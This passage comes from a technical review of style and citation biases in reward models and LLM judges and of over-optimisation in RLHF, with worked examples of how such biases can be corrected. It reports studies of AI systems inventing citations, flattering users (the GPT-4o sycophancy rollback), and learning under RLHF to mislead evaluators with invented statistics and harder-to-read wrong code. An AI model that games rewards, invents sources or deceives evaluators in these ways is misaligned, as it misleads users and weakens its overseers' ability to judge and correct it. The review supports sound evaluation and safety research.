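| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

If the units are standard deviations, as in LMSYS's regression, an increase of one standard deviation in either supporting or irrelevant citations is associated with about a 57% chance of winning in Search Arena. In SciArena, the chance is 54% for supporting citations and 46% for irrelevant or contradicting ones. General users apparently rewarded citations whether or not they backed the claim, while researchers penalised those that didn't.

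The coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 may not be as close as they look. With 800 votes, each has a margin of error of at least ±0.14, and their difference has a margin of about ±0.2, so supporting citations could still have a noticeably larger effect. Answers with more claims also tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect length. But sampling error alone can't easily explain why irrelevant citations helped in one arena and bad ones hurt in the other.

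The raters are an obvious explanation. The first 102 SciArena voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Someone who knows a field may notice that a cited paper is about something else. Many of the irrelevant citations in Search Arena would also have been easy to miss at a glance. Miroyan and colleagues inspected them and found tangential sources, invented connections and claims that differed subtly from the cited page.

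The answers in the two studies also differed. SciArena gave both chatbots the same 30 passages from papers and removed most of the formatting. In Search Arena, each chatbot ran its own searches, so a long list of sources could reflect a better search. The model sonar-pro won 63.9% of the time with a large search context and 57.6% with a medium one, and models with larger contexts cited more. SciArena also combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so its negative coefficient could come mainly from the contradictions. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that expertise makes people check sources. Testing that would require showing both groups the same answers and recording which links they opened.

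With the number of citations held fixed, links to technical sites, community platforms and social media were associated with slightly more wins in Search Arena, and links to Wikipedia with slightly fewer, so users weren't simply rewarding prestigious sources either. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about news.

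### More sources or more citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found that researchers preferred *fewer* citations. That seems to contradict the small positive coefficient in the original analysis. The explanation is probably that Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the variety of sources. They measured variety with Shannon entropy,

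$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$.

| Citations in the answer | Count | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Four papers, once each | 4 | 2.00 |
| Four papers, three times each | 12 | 2.00 |
| Four papers, one of them nine times | 12 | 1.21 |
| Twelve papers, once each | 12 | 3.58 |

The second row has eight more citations than the first but no new source. When a regression includes diversity, the coefficient for count mostly reflects this kind of repetition. Without diversity, it combines the effect of repetition with the benefit of citing more papers, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found a value near zero.

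Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression in which some effects are common to all the data and others vary by group:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \succ B) = X\beta + Zu.$$

The coefficients $\beta$ are the shared effects of features such as citation count, diversity and length. The terms in $u$ let the baseline, and sometimes the effect of a feature, differ between subjects, question types or pairs of chatbots, so diversity can matter more in medicine than in engineering. The model assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution around zero, which keeps a subject with few votes from getting an extreme estimate. Hou and colleagues also controlled for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

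They fitted the same kind of model to the verdicts of four LLM judges and to 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: count | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
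| Humans | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | Not significant |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | Not significant | +8.8 | Not significant |
| Qwen 3 | +6.2 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | Not significant | Not significant |

The human figures for ResearchQA are larger but much less certain, since 169 comparisons leave a margin of roughly eight points. In SciArena, all four judges rewarded diversity about three to four times as strongly as people did. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained as a judge, also penalised citation count more than three times as strongly as people did. A team that used it to label data could end up with a policy that cites too little, whereas the usual worry is that a policy will cite too much.

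Unlike the LLM judges, human annotators in both datasets could open the sources. But the judges also missed a problem visible in the text. Some ResearchQA answers had numbered citations with no entry in the reference list, or listed references that were never cited. A one-standard-deviation rise in such mismatches lowered the human win rate by 10.1 points and had no significant effect on any judge.

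Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its main text unchanged. Wrong past years, future years and titles with shuffled words all lowered the judges' preference for that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges, even though a reader who clicked on the swapped links would land on the wrong papers. Wrong past years also lowered the preference more than future years, which are impossible. The judges therefore responded to the contents of a reference list, but not in proportion to the trouble each error would cause a reader.

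### Adding authority to an answer

The regression results are correlations, so paired edits give more direct evidence about judges. In an early test, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs and had six judges choose again. Verdicts sometimes change without any edit, so the paper also measured how often judges gave the same verdict when shown the same pair twice.

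| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after adding a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The margin of error on each difference is about seven points, so the fake citations may not have affected the last two judges at all. Fake web addresses changed the fewest verdicts, while invented quotations and book references changed more. The measure counts every changed verdict, including changes against the answer with the citation, although in the case studies a judge explicitly favoured answers with citations.

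*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a plausible academic citation to an answer had almost no effect on its score on average. A language model inserted the citations into answers from nine question sets, 500 from each, and Llama-3.1-8B scored every answer from 1 to 10 with and without the citation. The citation changed the average score by about 0.02 overall, and by between −0.16 and +0.21 depending on the question set. It tended to raise scores on sets that test specialist knowledge, such as medical questions, and to lower them on arithmetic and common sense.

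These two results are compatible. If a citation raises half of the scores and lowers the other half, the average can stay the same while many verdicts change. Citations may also affect judges more when they compare two answers than when they score one alone. The two tests also used different judge models, so the results don't show that fake citations have stopped affecting newer judges.

In the same test by Xu and colleagues, signs of low authority affected scores more than signs of high authority. Putting "GPT-4:" in front of an answer changed its score by about 0.01 on average, while "GPT-2:" lowered it by 0.38. A rewrite meant to make the answer seem less authoritative lowered the score by 0.79. However, a note claiming that the response had been carefully revised raised the score by about 0.78, even though the answer was the same.

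When a judge compares two answers, labels saying what kind of author wrote them can greatly affect its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as coming from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, and measured how much the verdicts shifted when the labels were swapped. It reports a shift of 18 points for GPT-4o between "expert" and "unknown", and 7 points between "human" and "unknown". The judges almost never mentioned the label in their explanations, so a developer can't rule out this bias by reading a judge's reasons, even though some judges do openly praise citations.

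Some tests make the effect of authority look larger by changing other things at the same time. For example, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fake studies and academic jargon to wrong answers, and rewrites the correct ones in a casual, hedged and unformatted style. This is a reasonable stress test, but if a judge picks the wrong answer, the cause could be the fake study, the jargon or the hedging in the other answer.

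Citations can also mislead a language model that is answering questions rather than judging answers. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations in about 220,000 prompts. Both kinds of citation raised the rate of false or unsupported output in the seven models tested. The prestige of the publication hardly mattered, so the models seem to react more to the form of a citation than to the publication it names. The same may not hold for judges, but changing only the journal's name would be an easy way to test this.

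### More citations after training

A reward for visible citations could teach a policy to invent them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in open language models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The stages begin with a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimization (DPO). The models answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine without searching.

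| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer, Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Citations per answer, Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Citations per answer, OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Odds of an invented citation, relative to base | 1 | 10 | 17 | 17 |

The number of citations rose, and so did the odds that an answer contained an invented one. Most of the rise in the odds came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so a preference for citations can't explain it. DPO then increased the number of citations by 50% to 75% and multiplied the odds by another 1.7. That fits a preference for answers that look well sourced, but an answer with more citations also has more chances to include an invented one.

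After training, the models gave at least one invented citation in an estimated 34% of answers to a plain question, 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer, and 74% when it asked for at least two academic citations. A model that follows instructions but doesn't know a suitable paper could invent one when asked for citations, even without any reward for them. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because no run changed the reward.

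Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only four surface features of an answer's citations and had no information about whether the sources existed. It scored the final version of OLMo 2 higher than the base model in 86% of pairs. This fell to 79% when the test was limited to pairs whose citation counts differed by no more than one, but many of those pairs still compared one citation with none. So a scorer that used only surface features would favour the model that invents more sources. This doesn't establish whether real reward models do the same, but the automated search described earlier gives some reason for concern, since it found one that favoured unsourced quotations from named officials.

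### Rewards that check the source

Several recent training methods show the scorer some of the source text. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a system that searches for documents and writes long reports. Its citation reward first measures what fraction of the cited document numbers match a document in the system's store. An LLM judge then compares each claim with the cited text. It scores support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and relevance separately as 1 or 0. The reward combines the two as an F1 score, which is zero if either is zero. A relevant passage earns 1 if it fully supports the claim, 0.67 if it partly supports it, and nothing if it is only on the same topic.

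The judge decides whether each uncited claim needs a citation. Otherwise, a policy could avoid penalties by citing only its safest claims.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with a weight of 0.6 on the F1 score and 0.4 on format, so a report with tidy citations that support nothing could still earn up to 0.4. Its instructions also have the judge count a statement as partially supported if more than half of it matches the passage, even if a small portion contradicts it. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 60 and the report said "over 60", the statement could still get partial credit because most of the words match, even though the error could hurt someone.

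*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains language models to write peer reviews and replies to them, also tries to prevent citation stuffing. It penalises a text with more than 3.5 citations per source and usually limits it to two to five references. The first rule targets the kind of repetition that human voters disliked in Hou and colleagues' analysis. The second is cruder, since some questions need more than five sources. Another part of the reward gives a point when the citations in the text exactly match the reference list. A policy could earn that point by putting an invented paper in both places, so the reward needs its separate check against outside sources.

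A well-designed reward doesn't guarantee that citations will support their claims more often after training. To show whether they do, a developer would have to report three figures from before and after training: the number of citations, the share whose source supports the claim, and the share of claims needing a source that have one. If the number of citations doubles while the share that support their claims falls from 80% to 60%, the number of supporting citations rises by half, but the number of unsupporting ones quadruples. Naboulsi's results can't show whether support improves, because the grading recorded no case of a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support. That probably reflects the grading more than the models.

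### What a scorer needs to see

Developers can treat a preference for citations as evidence about support only if the scorer has the cited passage, with enough of the surrounding text to show any limits on the finding. The scorer also needs a record of which claim each citation is meant to support and whether a program or a person has confirmed that the source exists. For human annotators, Hou and colleagues suggest clear instructions on citation quality and tools that show the relevant passage.

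A developer can then test whether the scorer uses the passage. The answer stays the same, and only the text behind the citation changes.

| Passage supplied for the citation | Where the score should fall |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Above the same answer without a citation |
| Covers the topic but not the claim | No higher than the answer without a citation |
| Contradicts the claim | Below all the others |

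If the three scores are equal, the passage does not affect the score. The reverse test keeps a supporting passage fixed and changes only how the citation looks, for example by replacing a link with an author and year, naming a famous university, or repeating the same reference. Those changes should have little effect on the score.

Confirming that a source exists is difficult. Naboulsi's first check, which looked up citations in five databases, agreed with human labels only 46% of the time and left 35% of citations unresolved. Naboulsi then had a language model with web access recheck the citations that the databases hadn't confirmed. When a search finds nothing, the scorer should receive the result as "unverified". If the scorer treated every such source as fake, a policy would learn to cite only what is easy to look up. Treating them all as real would again reward invented references.

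## What happens when a policy is trained on the score

A reward model's preference for bold text or citations begins to matter when a developer uses its scores to choose answers or train a policy. Both uses favour whatever raises the score, and style is usually easier to change than correctness. Suppose a policy gets a hard question right 1% of the time and uses bold text in 40% of its answers. If a developer draws 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one is correct, but at least one will almost certainly contain bold text. In training, a habit such as bolding key terms also carries over to all other prompts, whereas learning one fact helps with only a few questions.

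### The best of sixteen

A hypothetical example shows how much a style preference can reduce quality. Let an answer's score be $S = Q + T$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $T$ is what the reward model adds or subtracts for style. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and have correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation is 1 for $Q$ and $s$ for $T$.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. Call this number $m_{16}$. The top-scoring answer is therefore expected to score $m_{16}$ standard deviations of $S$ above average, and its expected quality is

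$$E[Q_{\text{selected}}] = m_{16}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(Q,S)}{\text{SD}(S)} = 1.77 \times \frac{1+\rho s}{\sqrt{1+s^2+2\rho s}}.$$

| Standard deviation of style | Correlation with quality | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain from style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.85 | −0.22 | 3.07 |

A developer who looked only at the score would think the third row was the best result, although its quality gain is less than half that of the first. In the last row, best-of-16 selection returns worse answers than picking one at random. This happens only when $1 + \rho s$ is negative, which requires style to vary more than quality and the two to be negatively correlated. They might be on prompts that ask for short answers, where every extra heading breaks the instruction. A positive correlation increases the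 quality gain, which reaches 1.13 with $s = 2$ and $\rho = 0.3$.

Real scores aren't normal, and nobody has measured these values of $s$ and $\rho$ for a real reward model. The example also can't show quality rising at first and falling later, which often happens in practice. Drawing 100 answers instead of 16 increases $m$ from 1.77 to 2.51, which makes every gain or loss in the table 42% larger but never turns a gain into a loss. Quality can only rise and then fall if the relationship between score and quality changes as the score increases.

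### Repeating the selection

Training can change that relationship because the policy writes new answers after each update. If answers with bold text score well in one batch, the next batch has more bold text, and the reward model then scores answers that are more heavily formatted.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this, but perhaps less than one might expect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, restate a standard result about where training ends up if it fully optimises the score minus the penalty. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The final policy is

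$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward model adds $w$ points for a list, and lists are otherwise unrelated to the score, then training multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{w/\beta}$. With a bonus of 0.2 points, which hardly matters in a single comparison, a policy that starts with lists in 40% of its answers ends with them in 45% if $\beta = 1$, 83% if $\beta = 0.1$, and over 99.9% if $\beta = 0.02$. Real runs usually stop well before reaching these final shares, and developers often rescale their scores, so these figures aren't predictions. But they show why a preference that looks negligible in a paired-edit test can still dominate a policy's style.

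Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the score but no longer raises quality. One reason is that the policy runs out of easy improvements, so its answers then differ mostly in style. Another is that the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the preference data. For example, bolding two key terms may help a reader. A reward model trained on answers with zero to three bold phrases may keep adding points for more, even at twenty, which probably won't help.

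### Policies trained for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues tested their contaminated reward models in all three uses of the score. Best-of-n selection had the mildest effect. They used a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists to choose among answers from a Llama chat model that already used a lot of formatting. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

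For DPO, the same Llama model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each. Bold text and lists both became more common with every reward model they tried, including the one whose training data contained neither. In the paired-edit test, that reward model had chosen the version with a list only 51% of the time. Lists probably became more common because they tend to occur with other things it rewards, such as length or completeness. A neutral result on paired edits therefore doesn't guarantee that training won't change how often a feature appears.

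The clearest results come from a different starting policy, which rarely used bold text. The reward model used to train it scored the bold version higher in 83% of paired edits and the list version higher in 80%. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same number of reward-model scores. Offline DPO collected all the answers before training. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the updated policy generated new answers for each round. PPO scored new answers throughout training.

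| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K (maths) | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

Bold text went from about one answer in 270 to more than one in four under iterative DPO, while accuracy in mathematics and programming moved by a few points at most. After its first round, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline one, on a third of the data. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from writing and scoring new answers, and not from the number of pairs. (The comparison with accuracy is a little unfair to the reward model, since the training prompts were mostly general requests, and nobody would expect them to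 teach much mathematics.)

On AlpacaEval, a common chatbot benchmark, the iterative policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but the judge is GPT-4, which strongly favoured bold text in the earlier paired edits, and the adjustment doesn't correct for bold text.

This result can also occur without deliberate contamination. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues include a policy from an earlier project that some of them had worked on. It had the same starting point and was also trained with iterative DPO, but its reward model had not been deliberately biased. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

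### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can also make wrong answers harder to recognise, which would be less visible than a change in formatting. They used PPO to train two small language models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers knew which outputs were correct for both tasks.

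The question-answering policy trained on either a reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments or one learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who tended to write two or three simple tests.

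Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
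| Questions, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two options.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions whether the answers came from the model before or after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. The effect also depends on what PPO rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

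Some of what the policies learned resembles the style preferences described earlier. In one example, the trained policy supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as proof that the answer was correct. The untrained policy also made things up, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Its arguments also contradicted themselves more often, which exposed the error. Consistency is normally a good quality in an argument, so a reward model that favours it isn't obviously biased, but the preference does harm when a consistent argument supports a wrong answer.

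After training, the policy wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one published pair of incorrect programs, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The study is strong evidence that optimising an imperfect stand-in for human judgement can raise approval without raising correctness. It is weaker evidence about style preferences, because the programming reward was not a learned reward model and nobody edited the arguments to find out which features persuaded people. The models are also small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

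### A score that kept rising

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues observed over-optimisation in a much newer model. They trained versions of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on two tasks where no program can check the answer. In one, the policy replied to people in counselling conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences.

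The training method, a variant of the GRPO algorithm, resembles the best-of-16 example. At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. Training then made it more likely to write the answers that scored above the average for their prompt, and less likely to write the others. Baldo and colleagues repeated this for 200 steps and regularly tested the policy on benchmarks not used in training. For counselling they used MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For stories they used EQ-Bench, which a language model scores out of 100.

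| Benchmark and judge | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval, Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| MindEval, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 |
| EQ-Bench, GLM 5.2 | 58.9 | 54.8 |

The reward model's score kept rising on both tasks. Baldo and colleagues treat a rising score with falling benchmark performance as the sign of over-optimisation, a criterion from earlier work on learned rewards.

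The best of many noisy measurements tends to be a little too high, so some decline from the best checkpoint is expected even if nothing goes wrong. The three MindEval judges rated the same conversations, so one judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the fall, but an unlucky set of conversations could. Stronger evidence for a real decline is that the same rise and fall appeared when the policy trained on whole conversations, and again with a retrained reward model. However, all the judges are language models, and no patients or psychologists took part in the benchmark.

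The extra reward came from repeated words and patterns in the outputs. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The counselling replies also became longer, and tended to ask several questions at once or end by offering two options. Of MindEval's five criteria, the rating for sounding natural and free of formulas fell most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52. The rating for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

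Each of these habits is acceptable in a single reply. A counsellor can reasonably begin a sentence with "Okay", for example. But as with repeated excuses for refusing, the reward model scores each reply without seeing the others, so it can't penalize repetition across them. Training can therefore produce a policy that begins thousands of replies the same way, even if the score for each one is reasonable.

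The habits also spread to text that the reward model didn't score. The policy wrote out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these notes that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% by the end.

### Three cases from released chatbots

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its announcement credited "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a high score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. This was not the version people could download. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The blogger Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

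LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals' and often included emoticons. The downloadable version ranked below several older models when LMArena tested it.

A company tuned a model for people's votes, and the tuned model wrote in the style that arena votes tend to favour. We can only infer how much the style contributed to its rank. Arena's style adjustment lowered that rank, which is consistent with the style having helped, but the two versions of the model may also have differed in other ways. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that it is unclear how much difference the modification made, and that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. Meta's description of the model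 as chat-optimised doesn't show whether Meta used a reward model to train it. Removing the formatting from the published answers and collecting new votes would have answered part of the question.

The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

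That can happen without any signal changing. In a made-up example, the main reward subtracts 0.5 points for flattery and the users' ratings add 1 point. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If the weights move to 60% and 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.1 points, and training begins to encourage it.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. Its evaluations on fixed datasets looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a policy that had learned to please raters would be expected to do well in them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial liked the update. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to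 reverse it three days later.

The account shows that a model can please users in a trial and still behave in a way its developer considers unacceptable, but not that the thumbs ratings caused the change. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that each change, including those to memory and to the freshness of the model's information, "may have played a part". An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model retrained without the new signal. Sycophancy is also more than style, since agreeing with a bad plan changes the content of the advice.

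In 2026, ChatGPT began to fill its answers with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal had favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. If both figures cover the same traffic, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins roughly 80 times as often as other responses. The habit still spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the reward and filtering creature words from the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than its predecessor. A style preference can therefore outlast the reward signal that produced it if text from the affected model ends up in later training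 data.

### Signs to watch for during training

A developer can estimate how training will change a feature before it starts, because the covariance in the best-of-16 formula works for any feature, not only quality. The developer draws several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and measures each feature's covariance with the score among answers to the same prompt. Under the formula for training with a penalty, the average amount of a feature initially changes by about this covariance divided by $\beta$. If 40% of answers have lists and lists add 0.2 points, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, this predicts that the share of answers with lists will rise to about 45%, in line with the earlier calculation.

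This check misses anything the policy doesn't write yet, such as replies that start with "Okay", so the developer should repeat it on new answers as training goes on.

The most important warning sign during training is a reward score that keeps rising while a separate measure of quality stalls or falls. That measure must not share the reward model's biases. A judge that favors bold text can't reveal that a policy overuses it, and a trial based on users' ratings is a poor check on a reward based on users' ratings. Questions with known answers, or a small sample of responses that experts check without a time limit, work better.

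The developer should also track features such as answer length and the frequency of bold text, lists, hedges, refusals and citations on a fixed set of prompts, and compare them with the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. A rise in lists, for example, may be an improvement if the starting policy used too few. A rise is more worrying when it is just as large on prompts where the feature doesn't help, such as requests for plain text, as on prompts where it does.

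A program can find many of the habits that nobody thought to list by looking for words and openings that have become more common since training began. It would have flagged "galactic". The program needs to compare answers to many different prompts, because a single answer can't show that a phrase is repeated across answers. If the policy reasons in writing, the program should check the reasoning too.

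For tasks with a known right answer, it also helps to have people judge a few outputs from each stage and record how often they approve wrong ones. If that rate rises, the policy is becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate, and a rising overall approval rate is no longer evidence of improvement. Wen and colleagues found that a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, was little better than guessing at identifying their trained policy's errors. Probing had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

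Doubts from people who use the model a lot deserve weight even when the metrics look fine. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on such doubts, even when user trials look good. If a tester says that the answers have started to sound alike, the developer can count the features they share.

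## Correcting a reward model and checking the correction

A developer who finds a harmful style preference can change the preference data, the reward model's design, the finished reward model, or the reward that the policy receives during training. Changing the data or the design requires retraining the reward model. Editing a finished model takes far fewer resources, but it can remove only what the developer can isolate in the model's scores or internal activity.

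### Changing the data

Deleting the pairs that contain a feature is the simplest correction, and it may not be enough. After Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text, their reward model still chose the bold version in 57.5% of paired edits, perhaps because of a leaning that the base model brought. (With 200 edits, the true rate could be as low as 51%.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs, a method called counterfactual augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o write it into the rejected answer. They then labeled the originally preferred answer as better than the rewritten one. They mixed in some Chatbot Arena pairs to limit the shift in the training data, and trained their reward models on the combined pairs.

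The worked example with lists shows how this changes a weight. Only the winning answer had a list in 42% of pairs, and only the losing answer had one in 12%, which gave lists a bonus of ln(42/12), or 1.25 points. Neither answer had a list in another 18%. If the developer copies the pairs without lists and adds a list to each losing answer, there are 30 pairs in which only the loser has a list for every 42 in which only the winner does, and the bonus falls to ln(42/30), or 0.34. The method doesn't specify how many copies to add, and with two copies of each pair the weight becomes ln(42/48), or −0.13, so the reward model penalises lists.

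Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and the readers' skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1), while length improved by only 3.4 points. Because the skew gap halved while miscalibration fell by less than a fifth, the corrected models choose responses with these features at closer to the readers' rate but still often disagree with readers on individual pairs.

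Tied pairs are a gentler option. A tie consists of two equally good answers that differ only in style, and the developer labels each of them the winner half of the time. If $m$ is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero. In the list example, adding one tie for every original pair lowers the bonus to ln(0.92/0.62), or 0.39. Three ties per pair lower it to 0.17. More ties bring it closer to zero but never make it negative, so in this simple case ties can't create a penalty for lists. They can still remove a preference that readers share, because labelling a table and a paragraph as equally good is a mistake when the table is more useful.

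Some ties change the model little in training. The slope of the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$, which is about eleven times as large for a tie whose two versions differ by 1.25 points as for one whose versions differ by 0.1. Moya and colleagues therefore score a pool of candidate ties with a model trained on the original data and keep those with the largest gaps. This selection requires no knowledge of which features are spurious beyond what was used to make the ties.

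They tested the idea by using DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommended hotels, and details such as the building's age correlated with better hotels in training but with worse ones in the test. In the second, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test.

| Ties added | Hotel task | Emoji task |
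|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The choice of ties clearly matters, but these tasks were built so that a program could make perfect ties. Shortening an answer or removing its hedges without changing its content is harder than deleting its emojis, and making reliable ties for ordinary preference data remains an open problem.

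### Separate outputs for style and quality

A developer can also give the reward model two output layers, or heads. ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, trains one head to track length and discourages the quality head from doing so. The developer then discards the length head and uses only the quality score. Shinoda and colleagues describe such methods as effective but note that they require retraining or a change of architecture, which is expensive if a new preference appears every few months.

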